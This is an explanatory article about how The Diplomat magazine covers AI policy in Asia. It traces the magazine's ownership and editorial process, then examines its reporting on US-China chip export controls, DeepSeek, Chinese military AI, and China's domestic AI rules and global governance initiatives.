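# The Diplomat's coverage of AI policy and tech geopolitics in Asia

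## The magazine and how its AI articles are produced

The Diplomat is an English-language online magazine about the politics, security and society of the Asia-Pacific. Minh Bui Jones, David Llewellyn-Smith and Sung Lee founded it in Australia in 2001 as a print title, and the first issue came out in April 2002. It is now based in Washington, D.C., and no longer has a print edition. By its own count it publishes more than 6,000 articles a year, and in 2020 it reported two million unique visitors a month.

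Those articles usually discuss AI as part of another subject, such as a trade dispute, an army's plans or a new law in Seoul. A few terms recur. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technologies abroad or require a licence for it; in this coverage the goods are mostly advanced chips. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are publicly available. AI governance means the laws, standards and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

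### Owner, formats and price

James Pach, an Australian who had moved to Tokyo in 1989 and worked there as an English teacher and freelance translator, bought the magazine in December 2007 through his translation company. He first tried to save the print edition. *Diplomat mag set for relaunch*, a report on the Australian media-trade site Mumbrella, described a plan to raise the print run from 13,500 to 25,000 copies with the September 2009 issue. A reply below the report, apparently from someone at the magazine, added that the relaunch would also bring a network of bloggers, podcasts, and digital editions in Japanese and Mandarin. The print edition kept losing money, and in August 2009 the magazine went entirely online, where the blogs and podcasts continued. The company closed the Sydney office and moved the headquarters to Tokyo.

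Some sources name the owner as Trans-Asia Inc. and others as MHT Corporation, but these are the same company. According to MHT Corporation's website, Trans-Asia took its new name on 1 November 2021 from a new product that combines translation software with human translators. The Diplomat's *Commerce Disclosure* still uses the old name, while its jobs site uses the new one, with the same Tokyo address and phone number. Both also list an American company, Diplomat Media Inc., in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington. MHT Corporation's *The Diplomat* dates "MHT's" purchase of the magazine to 2007, when the company was still called Trans-Asia. Pach founded the company in 1994, according to MHT Corporation's *History*, and is still the magazine's publisher. The magazine writes a lot about US–China rivalry, and nothing in these disclosures indicates that a government, party or think tank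 owns part of it.

The Diplomat launched a monthly digital magazine alongside its website in December 2014, filling it partly with long features that only subscribers could read. Luiss' *The Diplomat*, a notice from the library of an Italian university, reports that the digital magazine paused in September 2025 and that its content would move to the website. This looks right, except that the pause probably began after the September issue, since IDFR's *The Diplomat* (2025), a record in the library of Malaysia's diplomatic training institute, lists the contents of an issue 130 dated that month. In early 2025 The Diplomat's *Digital Subscriptions* still included twelve issues a year for 48 US dollars, but by November The Diplomat was offering only a "Digital Magazine Archive". AI was never a big part of the magazine. None of the 120 cover stories up to November 2024 has AI in its title, though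 the March 2025 issue carried a piece on Japan's approach to AI governance, as IDFR records.

The website has had a metered paywall since February 2016, when Pach announced in The Diplomat (2016) that readers would get five free articles a month and pay five dollars a month to read more. In early 2025, readers still got five free articles a month, and full access cost 80 dollars a year. Universities and ministries can buy access for everyone on their premises, so their staff may never notice the paywall. Readers without a subscription who trace an AI story back through the archive will use up their free articles in an afternoon. The company also sells advertising, job listings and sponsored articles.

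### Who edits a piece about AI

The Diplomat's masthead in late 2025 had no technology editor. It listed Shannon Tiezzi as editor-in-chief, Catherine Putz as managing editor, Sebastian Strangio as Southeast Asia editor, Sudha Ramachandran as South Asia editor and Ankit Panda as editor-at-large. There was no East Asia editor, although much of the AI news comes from China, Japan and South Korea. Tiezzi, who specialises in China, presumably handles those articles. Technology was also missing from the coverage areas on the same page, which were geopolitics, defence and intelligence, "environment, human security and development", and arts and popular culture.

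The Diplomat's regional organisation extends to writers' assignments and the filing of articles. The Diplomat (2016) advertised for a regular paid writer on Southeast Asia to produce one article a week of 600 to 800 words, covering the individual countries and the region as a whole. AI policy would be a very small part of that coverage. The magazine filed a July 2024 interview about Chinese AI under "Economy" and "East Asia", and one from January 2024 about governing AI under "Security" and "East Asia".

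These editors would probably catch a mistake about which Chinese ministry issued a rule or what a Vietnamese politician stands for, but they are more likely to miss a wrong claim about a chip's performance or a model's abilities. The magazine publishes six thousand articles a year, or about sixteen a day. Even if the masthead leaves out junior staff, a team of that size cannot rework the figures in each one. Diplomat Risk Intelligence, the magazine's consulting arm, lists Qiheng Chen, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, among its experts, but Chen has no evident part in editing the website.

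So the technical knowledge in an AI piece has to come mostly from whoever wrote it or spoke in it. How much a reader can find out about that person, and about what anyone did to check them, depends on whether the piece is a staff podcast, an interview in the Trans-Pacific View series, a contributed article or a republished article.

### Podcasts

Staff have the most control over the podcasts. The Diplomat describes them to advertisers as weekly discussions of the geopolitical implications of current events, with regular guests. Panda, who specializes in nuclear weapons and missiles, is a host. Luke Hunt makes another set of episodes, which the magazine was promoting in October 2025 along with a new YouTube channel (The Diplomat, 2025).

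The news largely determines what each episode covers, as with the one on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The expertise comes from the hosts and the guest. Listeners can observe no check on a speaker's claims except the other person in the conversation, who may not know enough to object. Spoken figures also lack hyperlinks to their sources. A discussion of "geopolitical implications" assumes that the technical facts are settled, but they often aren't in the first weeks after a model's release.

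### The Trans-Pacific View

Mercy A. Kuo interviews experts for The Diplomat's numbered series, the Trans-Pacific View. According to her author page, *Mercy A. Kuo*, she holds an Oxford doctorate in modern history, worked as a CIA analyst on Northeast and Southeast Asia, and was later an executive at a business-risk consultancy. The series comes out roughly weekly, with no. 395 appearing at the start of January 2024 and no. 421 in July. Of the eleven pieces on her page between October 2023 and early January 2024, four concern semiconductors, technology regulation, China's internet regulator or AI.

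Every interview opens with the same sentence, in which Kuo seeks out experts "for their diverse insights into U.S. Asia policy". This focus on U.S. policy shapes her questions, so AI comes up as something Washington has to deal with, and much less as something a Korean hospital or an Indonesian school might use.

*China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence* (Kuo, 2024) illustrates the format with five prompts to William C. Hannas, lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Four are exam-style instructions to examine a correlation, identify programmes, analyse a link and assess measures. One answer includes Chinese characters in brackets, so the exchange was very likely written. Hannas answers each prompt in several paragraphs, and Kuo asks no follow-up questions. When Hannas cites a survey by his own team in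 which 84 percent of the Chinese AI scientists who replied favoured brain-inspired research, Kuo does not ask how many replied or how the team selected them.

This isn't necessarily a defect, because an expert with uninterrupted room to set out a position can say more than a news story would quote. Guests can also challenge a prompt, even though Kuo does not challenge their answers. When Kuo (2024), in *China and Global Governance of AI*, asked Jeff Alstott of the RAND research institute to identify guardrails for governing AI, he began by objecting that "AI" covers too much to be a useful target of governance. But the reader has to treat each interview as one side's statement, because Kuo chooses the guest and the topics, the guest supplies all the expertise, and any checking is not visible in the published text.

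Readers can also easily count the same source twice, because the standfirst, the one- or two-sentence summary under a headline, gives only the guest's name ("Insights from William C. Hannas"). For no. 422, *China’s Bid to Lead the World in AI*, also in July 2024, Kuo (2024) interviewed Huey-Meei Chang, introducing her as a specialist at the same centre and co-editor, with Hannas, of the same 2023 book on Chinese AI. Kuo then interviewed Hannas and Chang together for no. 488, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. Someone who finds the three interviews separately might think that several analysts had reached similar conclusions independently, when all three draw on one small team.

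*Trans-Pacific View* is the name of both Kuo's interview series and a section of The Diplomat's website. The section includes Kuo's interviews and articles by outside writers, such as one by Tian He and Anton Malkin on American semiconductor policy, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a piece is an interview or an outside article.

### Contributed articles

Contributed articles are written by outside writers, such as academics or think-tank researchers, and express the writers' own views. A July 2026 article on China's "AI governance offensive" is a recent example. Contributors normally choose their own subjects, and the editors' main power is to reject a piece.

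According to its *Write for us* page in March 2024, The Diplomat welcomed unsolicited work, preferred original reporting and analysis to commentary, and took only pieces about the Asia-Pacific. It asked for blog posts of 400 to 800 words and features of about 1,200 to 1,500. Writers who had heard nothing within three business days could take the piece elsewhere. That schedule leaves little time to send a draft to an outside specialist, a step the guidelines do not mention.

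They do require writers to give their sources as hyperlinks. This is the best check available on any of the four routes, because readers can open the cited law or study and see whether it supports the sentence. But links can break, and some lead to the writer's own earlier work. The length limits also restrict detail, since an 800-word post on a national AI law has room for perhaps two of its provisions and an opinion about them.

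Contributors had to supply a biography and say whether they wanted payment, which an editor had to agree in advance. The submission form had no field for funding or conflicts of interest. The terms suggest that many contributors write for free. If so, the people best placed to write are those whose employers already pay them to develop views on policy. This isn't improper, and such people often know the subject best. Readers should still check what the writer's institute does and who funds it before relying on the argument. The most common mistake with a contributed article is to quote it as the view of *The Diplomat* itself.

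### Republished articles

A republished article is a piece that also appears on another outlet's or institute's site. CSET's website, for example, carries Kuo's July 2024 interview with Hannas. The regional news site Asia Sentinel announced a partnership with The Diplomat on 15 November in *New Partnership, Same Independent Voice* (2025), and told subscribers that they might already have noticed The Diplomat's stories on its site. The Diplomat can also take articles from elsewhere, since its submission form had a box for previously published work.

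Outlets tend to republish pieces that suit them; an institute, for example, posts the interviews its own staff gave. Republishing adds no expertise or checking, and CSET's copy opens with Kuo's standard introduction, word for word. But readers can mistake an unchallenged interview on a research centre's website for research, or two copies in a list of search results for two sources. Comparing the opening lines and bylines can help them avoid counting a copy as corroboration.

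The one real use of copies is to get around the paywall legally, but they may be incomplete. CSET's page for interview no. 488 has only the first question and answer.

The Diplomat also has a looser link to think tanks: an old page recommends partner sites, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, the Lowy Institute's blog in Sydney and the East-West Center. The recommendations suggest that the magazine belongs to the same professional circle as these institutions, though they do not show that it exchanges articles with them. Most of its outside writers on AI come from that circle or one close to it.

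### Independent ratings

AllSides and Media Bias Fact Check are American organisations that rate news outlets. AllSides' page, *The Diplomat*, lists the magazine as "Not Rated". Media Bias Fact Check's page, *The Diplomat Magazine*, which its editors updated on 10 November 2026, rates it "Least Biased" with "High" factual reporting and records no failed fact checks. The organisation cites as its reasons strong sourcing, named authors and criticism that goes issue by issue instead of following a party line.

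The rating is mildly reassuring, but it should probably not change anyone's view of the magazine's AI coverage much. The bias score measures left against right, while disagreements about Chinese AI tend to be between people who want to restrict China's access to technology and people who think restriction backfires, and both American parties include both groups. The raters discuss articles about Taiwan, Japan's government and US tariffs, but none about AI. A clean fact-check record also means little if nobody has checked the claims, and few fact-checkers examine claims about Chinese research programmes. The rating page is also out of date in places. It still lists Trans-Asia Inc. as the publisher, five years after the company changed its name, and a monthly digital magazine that seems to have stopped in 2025.

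## US–China competition, chips and military AI

In July 2024, Mercy Kuo interviewed the CSET researchers William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang. Hannas called China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 credible, and Chang called it "plausible, even probable". Chang's forecast depends heavily on whether China can get enough advanced chips, the subject of several articles that The Diplomat ran over the next year and a half.

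### Chang's forecast for 2030

Hannas listed China's strengths for Kuo: the volume and quality of its published research, state and private investment, AI teaching at every level of education, support from the Chinese diaspora, and an unmatched ability to put applications into use. He also said that China now supports its AI work through every channel for acquiring foreign technology that his team had earlier identified. These include recruitment programmes for specialists abroad, co-authored research and the facilities that American technology companies run in China. He thought the foreign and domestic efforts complement each other, so he did not consider Chinese research derivative. He criticised Washington for having no dedicated organisation to read openly published foreign science, and for using the little capacity it has to support secret intelligence collection.

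A list of one country's strengths cannot show who is ahead. Chang did compare the two countries, in the interview with Kuo, using three "usual predictors" of success in AI:

- Data: China supposedly has more material for training models. Much of it is of poor quality, but Chinese developers can clean it. The whole world is running out of training data anyway, so Chang called this one even.
- Computing power: the United States has an edge "for now", because China lags in high-end chips. Chang thought that American restrictions had worked temporarily, and listed the ways around them: using more chips of a weaker kind, buying through third parties, writing more efficient algorithms, having the training done elsewhere, investing in research and, hypothetically, stealing.
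- Talent: China wins, going by published papers, conference presentations, graduates, university rankings and patents.

Chang's total was a draw "with the momentum in China's favor".

The case for Chinese leadership in 2030 depends mostly on momentum, because a draw in 2024 doesn't make that outcome probable. Chang already rated China ahead on talent and level on data, so chips are the obvious area where it could gain ground. If the American lead in chips lasts, the same method gives roughly another draw in 2030.

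The talent score is also less secure than it looks. Papers, patents and graduates measure how much a country produces, but some of the talent China educates is working for its rival. Chang added that more than a third of AI researchers in the United States come from China, and called this a "slippery dynamic" without elaborating.

Chang also did not say how much each predictor should count. In The Diplomat's *The Most Misunderstood* (2024), Spadaccini argued the same month that scarce computing power now defined the competition more than superior algorithms did. If so, the American lead in chips should count for much more than one point out of three.

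Chang also favoured China because the West might have bet on the wrong technology. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "may end up at a dead end", Chang said, and China was also pursuing other routes to human-level AI. Some Chinese researchers try to reproduce abilities such as planning and intuition in software, others build mathematical models of the brain, and others work on connecting healthy people's brains to computers. So far, the evidence has gone against this part of the argument. Language models have kept improving, and American companies still have the strongest ones. China's best-known success since the interview, DeepSeek's R1, is also a language model.

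### Two explanations of DeepSeek

R1 at least looked like early support for Chang's view that China could work around the chip restrictions. In *DeepSeek and the AI Competition*, an episode of the magazine's Asia Geopolitics podcast, Panda and Putz asked what American anxiety over the company revealed about the state of the competition. The magazine published the episode with that question as its standfirst but without a transcript, so the hosts' answer is available only in the audio. Two Diplomat articles from February and April 2025 explain DeepSeek's success in ways that point to opposite policies.

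Zhipei Chi argued in The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) that the export controls had helped produce the rival they were meant to hold back. Chi accepted that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company struggled without the best chips. But if Chinese companies had been free to buy those chips, they might have copied the American habit of spending enormous sums on hardware, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it used 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for its Grok 3 model. Scarcity pushed them to get more out of weaker chips. The resulting models were cheap, and within two months Chinese internet services, electric-car makers, schools and government offices were using them.

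Chi then looks beyond DeepSeek, arguing that the country that gains most from AI may be the one that spreads it through the most sectors, whether or not it has the best models. Cheap models help China do that at home, and they appeal to poorer countries that could never afford the American approach. They also run on Chinese chips, so each new user expands the market for China's chipmakers. Chi writes that "the success of export controls could lead to the policy's failure".

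Chi made the best case against the controls among these articles, partly by agreeing that the United States leads in cutting-edge development and that the controls might help it stay there. Chi disputed that this lead matters more than wide adoption, but offered little evidence. Companies and schools had spent two months adding a chatbot to their services, which does not show that anyone became more productive. Wide adoption also takes a lot of computing power, since a model has to run every time someone uses it, so a shortage of chips would limit adoption too. Efficient methods also spread between countries, so an American company that learns them from DeepSeek and has ten times as many chips is still ahead.

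The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions* (April 2025) contains the best case for tighter controls, although it mostly reports that case rather than arguing it. Soon after R1 appeared, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, asking the White House to close two loopholes. Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through third parties (the letter gave Singapore as an example), and they could legally buy Nvidia's H20, its most advanced chip still outside the controls. According to the article, both sources may have helped Chinese companies work around the restrictions.

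If so, DeepSeek had more good chips than Washington intended, and the answer is to close the gaps in the export controls. Chi noted that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage also saw DeepSeek as a reason to strengthen the controls. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, though that doesn't make Amodei wrong.

Much of the April article criticises how the Trump administration was running the policy. On 9 April, after Trump had dined with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, news reports suggested that the White House would let H20 sales continue. Six days later it emerged that the administration had told Nvidia on 9 April that the company would need licences indefinitely. Meanwhile the administration was moving to cut the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, and had dismissed the National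 Security Council's senior director for technology. The article argues that a government can't expect strict controls to work while it weakens the office that applies them, and that companies can't plan around a policy that changes within a week.

R1 alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Liang's complaint is consistent with both, because a company can be short of chips and still have more than Washington wanted. What happened when Washington loosened the controls is better evidence.

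### China turns down the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China. China's government responded by limiting Chinese companies' access to it. In The Diplomat's *The US Is Selling H200 AI Chips to China* (2025), Chi Loong Chin set out to explain why it did so when China was at least two generations behind in high-end chip design.

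Chin's answer was CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips, which has become the global standard. Chinese developers who bought H200s would build their next models on CUDA, and the more they built, the harder it would be for Huawei or anyone else in China to establish an alternative. Some Americans wanted to sell the chips for this reason. Their opponents wanted to slow Chinese AI directly by blocking sales of all advanced American AI chips to China.

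Later events have supported Chin's account. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia had still sold none by mid-May, even though the administration had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Brookings' *Ball game's over* attributes the lack of sales to continuing objections from the Chinese government.

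This is awkward for both American camps. The plan to keep China dependent on Nvidia fails if China's government won't let companies buy Nvidia's chips. But people who say that controls drive China to make its own chips must explain why China preferred its own when it could have had better American ones. They could reply that, after years of restrictions, Chinese officials had already learned not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the damage Chi described was real, and lifting the controls came too late to undo it.

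*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an analysis from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, argues instead that China wants to keep its access to high-end American chips while it builds up its own industry, so selling it chips does not make it dependent on them. China's refusal of the H200 can still fit this strategy if Chinese companies have other ways of using American chips. They had at least two: smuggling, which Peters told the committee his department was working harder to stop, and renting.

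### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model by renting time on chips at a data centre in another country and sending its data and instructions over the internet. This is what Chang meant by outsourcing the training. The hardware never enters China, so a ban on shipping chips there does not prevent this.

The Commerce Department moved against the practice on 16 November 2026, more than two years after Chang's interview. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported for the Associated Press that the aim was to stop China from accessing American technology through overseas data centres. The new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, according to CNN reporting relayed in ChinaTechNews'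 *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). If the threshold for "significant volumes" is high, a Chinese company could perhaps spread its work over several data centres and stay below it in each.

The rule supports the House committee's side of the DeepSeek argument, at least in part. Officials probably would not have pursued it if they thought existing controls were keeping American computing power out of Chinese hands. The Commerce and Justice Departments had also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China. The investigation concerned the same route and country that the committee's letter had named, though it does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips.

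The April 2025 complaint about improvised policy still looks fair too. The administration issued the rule just before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and ChinaTechNews describes divisions among American officials over how to regulate sales of Nvidia's chips. Two weeks later, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds still thought the United States could either bargain over the controls with China or enforce them properly, though they considered something in between more likely.

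### The size of the computing gap

All of these arguments depend on how far behind China is in computing power. AI accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million of them at the end of 2025 and China would have 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The real gap is wider because the American chips are faster.

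The same paper qualifies its headline number by warning that a country's total matters less than whether it can bring enough chips together for a single leading developer. China could be far behind overall and still produce a frontier model by concentrating its chips, which might be easier for its government than for most because it directs industry so closely. The three-to-one ratio is therefore better evidence against Chi, whose argument is about running AI everywhere, than against Chang, whose forecast requires only a few very good Chinese developers.

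Chang also said that the American advantage might disappear "if the fate of a reborn Huawei is illustrative", and there is now some support for that. The United States and its allies have kept China from buying the newest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, but China owns several hundred machines of an older type. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, predicted in June that these would "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end processor dies during the year, for Huawei to package into accelerators. A die is the bare piece of silicon, and not every one ends up in a working product. The paper also argues for restricting the older machines, so its authors have reason to stress the danger. Still, it describes in some detail the first workaround on Chang's list, using more chips to make up for their lower quality.

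Chang's forecast still has about four years to run. The list of workarounds was good, as Washington has spent much of the time since then trying to block them. "Probable" was too strong for the evidence in the interview, and "plausible" still seems more accurate at the end of 2026, with American companies ahead in both models and chips.

### Chinese military AI

Hannas named military uses first when Kuo asked about the risks of Chinese AI. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its programme for building AI into weapons and command "intelligentization". The term follows "mechanization" and "informatization", which Chinese military writers use for the earlier introduction of engines and computer networks.

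The Diplomat article *Machines in the Alleyways* covers swarms of lethal drones that would find and attack targets on their own in urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan. According to CSET's summary, which has the same title, the article presents intelligentization as an effort to hand battlefield decisions to AI so that weapons could strike with minimal human oversight. The article draws on a report from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hannas and Chang work.

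The underlying evidence is research by people linked to the PLA. Such research is a good guide to what interests Chinese engineers but not to what a PLA brigade could do next year, because every large military funds a lot of research that never reaches its troops.

Other researchers have studied what the PLA writes for its own members. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. Takagi is a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, a potential opponent of the PLA. He found that the writers expected AI to change how commanders understand a battlefield and make decisions, how unmanned weapons fight, and how each side tries to influence what people think. They also worried about malfunctions, biased data, ethical problems and enemies deceiving the systems. The PLA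 appears more cautious in these articles than in the summary of *Machines in the Alleyways*.

Chinese military thinkers also still disagree about how much to leave to machines, and the idea that AI should make the decisions is at best one side's view. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy school in Bangalore, cites Wang Ronghui, a popular PLA scholar. Wang accepts that cooperation between people and machines makes fighting more efficient, but argues that winning takes initiative and creativity, which humans have to a greater degree. A more everyday danger, according to the paper, is that junior soldiers under pressure might rely on a chatbot in ways that override the manuals they trained with in peacetime.

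The war between Iran and the US and Israel seems to have strengthened the enthusiasts. Liu's *Iran war shows strategic value of AI* reported on a PLA Daily commentary that called the war a "turning point". According to the commentary, AI had for the first time been part of a whole campaign, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. It urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, which shows ambition but also suggests a belief that China's forces had some way to go.

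Meia Nouwens concluded in October 2025, in the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, that nobody can accurately measure how deeply AI has entered China's current forces, because systematic and reliable information isn't available. Outsiders can observe some uses, such as unmanned vehicles and aircraft. PLA researchers expect AI-supported command to come next, but Nouwens thinks it is a long way off. *Machines in the Alleyways* doesn't distinguish between the drones, which outsiders can already see, and the delegation of command, which is still mostly theoretical.

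Procurement records partly get around the problem. They are firmer evidence than newspaper commentaries or laboratory papers, since an army probably means to use what it pays for. Another CSET report uses 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. But contracts show only what the PLA ordered, and a system can arrive late, work badly or go unused.

### Nuclear weapons in South Asia and a war over Taiwan

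Two of The Diplomat's older articles on military AI are about other Asian flashpoints. Trisha Ray's *South Asia's Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* covers AI in South Asian nuclear forces. Its main point, as summarized in the standfirst, is that when a country adds a technology to its nuclear systems, other states will respond to what they think the technology can do, whatever the country intends.

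For example, suppose Indian engineers add AI to a system that tracks missile launchers, and intend it only for defence. Pakistani officers cannot inspect the software. If they believe it could find their launchers in time for India to destroy them, they have a reason to disperse the launchers or plan on firing sooner in a crisis, whether or not the system works.

The same reasoning applies to Taiwan. In a separate article, Ankit Panda asked how new military technologies would affect a war between China and the United States. American and Taiwanese planners have to prepare for Chinese drone swarms without knowing how good they are. If Nouwens is right that no outsider can measure the PLA's progress, those planners are working largely from perceptions, which articles like *Machines in the Alleyways* help form. A journalist who presents a research programme as a finished capability can therefore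 do some harm, even if every study in the article is real.

Jacob Parakilas was more careful about Agile Condor, an American system meant to bring AI to combat drones. He called it "a promising leap" with many challenges ahead, under the headline *Airborne AI: Not a Game Changer Yet*. The standfirst of Yuan-Chou Jing's article on China's plans for AI in warfare, by contrast, describes AI as "game-changing". The two articles don't contradict each other, because Jing was describing how others see the technology, while Parakilas was judging one piece of equipment. But a reader who wants to know what an army can do now will learn more from articles like Parakilas's.

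## China's AI rules at home and its diplomacy abroad

In April 2023, while China's rules for chatbots were still a draft, Arcesati and Chang (2023) argued in The Diplomat article *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* that the Communist Party was acting early largely to keep its internet censorship working. (Chang is Wendy Chang, not the CSET researcher Huey-Meei Chang.) They added that a government can move fast when nobody can challenge its restrictions. But they thought lawmakers elsewhere, including in Europe, might learn from how China was regulating both what goes into a language model and what comes out of it.

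Arcesati and Chang took the rules seriously as rules and were clear about what the Party wanted from them, which made their analysis better than much of the foreign commentary at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, complained that summer that outsiders kept making one of two mistakes. Some dismissed Chinese AI rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping can ignore them whenever he likes. Others used the rules to promote their own agendas, as when the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, called China's efforts a "wake up call" while announcing his own plans.

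### The regulator and the 2023 rules

The draft came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on a Georgetown University podcast that the CAC is the country's most important internet regulator. It polices online content and has powers over data and cybersecurity. It answers to both the Communist Party and the government.

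In July 2021, Chinese companies learned how far the powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) extend. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts how the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, into the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market. The CAC cited unspecified security risks and stopped DiDi from registering new users. *In a League of Its Own* (Kuo, 2023), a Diplomat interview from November 2023, is devoted to the CAC. Kuo spoke to Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, co-editor of a book on China's "smart state".

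By then the final generative AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, were in force. The CAC and other agencies had issued them in July 2023, and they took effect in August. They cover services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model internally without following them. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and obtain their training data lawfully. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Zou writes in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content, which is close to the motive Arcesati and Chang had described.

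But the final version was softer than the draft they had read. The draft made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large model could have done. The final text only requires them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Zhang (2024), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's AI laws gave the public little protection and mostly served to signal that the government wanted the industry to grow. She thought this leniency might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, at the risk of accidents or even disasters if the rules fell too far behind the technology. If Zhang is right, China was "blazing a trail" more by regulating early than by regulating strictly. DeepSeek released R1 while these rules applied, which would be hard to explain if Beijing had been holding its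 AI companies back, as a reader might infer from the headline.

### Rules for AI companions

Zhang's description fits 2026 less well. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on "human-like" AI services, which imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls the measures the first dedicated national rules of their kind. The measures exclude customer-service bots and study aids unless these involve sustained emotional interaction.

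Providers may not pander to users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or harm users' relationships with real people. Roeingh points out that these bans cover how a chatbot behaves on any topic, while the older rules mostly ban types of content. Minors may not have virtual partners. The service must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly talks about suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers need a security assessment at launch and again when they pass a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

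The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, a negligible sum for ByteDance or Alibaba. Even so, Tencent closed the companion feature in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and Alibaba closed its own when the measures took effect on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their companions to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them. The companies probably worried less about the fine than about the regulator's power to suspend a service, which DiDi's experience had shown to be a real risk.

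The rules do not work smoothly. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy, the app "may" require age checks, and teenagers can get past China's identity system by using another person's ID. The rules may also have aims beyond protecting users. Roeingh mentions observers who connect them to China's falling birth rate.

Still, later events support Arcesati and Chang's remark about Europe. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU KIDS Act that would make companies avoid features likely to leave children emotionally dependent on a chatbot. China already had a specific rule in force by then. There is no evidence that the Commission copied China, and European regulators had previously used privacy law in this area, as when Italy fined the maker of the companion app Replika 5 million euros in 2025.

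On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Schaefer had predicted a similar tightening in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments published that summer, with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may put out. That would be a real change from the approach described by another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, who noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrated on how companies apply them.

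### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

Schaefer had also discussed China's diplomacy with Shannon Tiezzi, The Diplomat's editor-in-chief, in November 2023. The Diplomat introduced their conversation by predicting that China would "play a major role in international rules" on AI. They referred to the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had just hosted at Bletchley Park, and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in October. The initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. Kuo interviewed Jeff Alstott of RAND on the same subject in January 2024.

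The prediction looks right. China followed the initiative in September 2024 with a plan for training and infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed an international organisation in Shanghai. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes a shift from building infrastructure and promoting the accompanying technical standards to reshaping norms and institutions.

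The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) launched on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xi announced the organization the next day in a speech to the World AI Conference.

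### The case against Xi's proposals

The Diplomat's *Keep an Eye on China's AI Governance Offensive* (2026) was a response to that speech. The piece also ran in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, and it is unclear which published it first. The author may be Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, but the evidence is only circumstantial. The Diplomat's author page describes her as a resident senior fellow at ASPI and a former adviser to a UN group on weapons in space, and the article's one extended historical comparison is with a treaty on space weapons. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) had already used the phrase "China's AI governance offensive" in May, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* on the site War on the Rocks.

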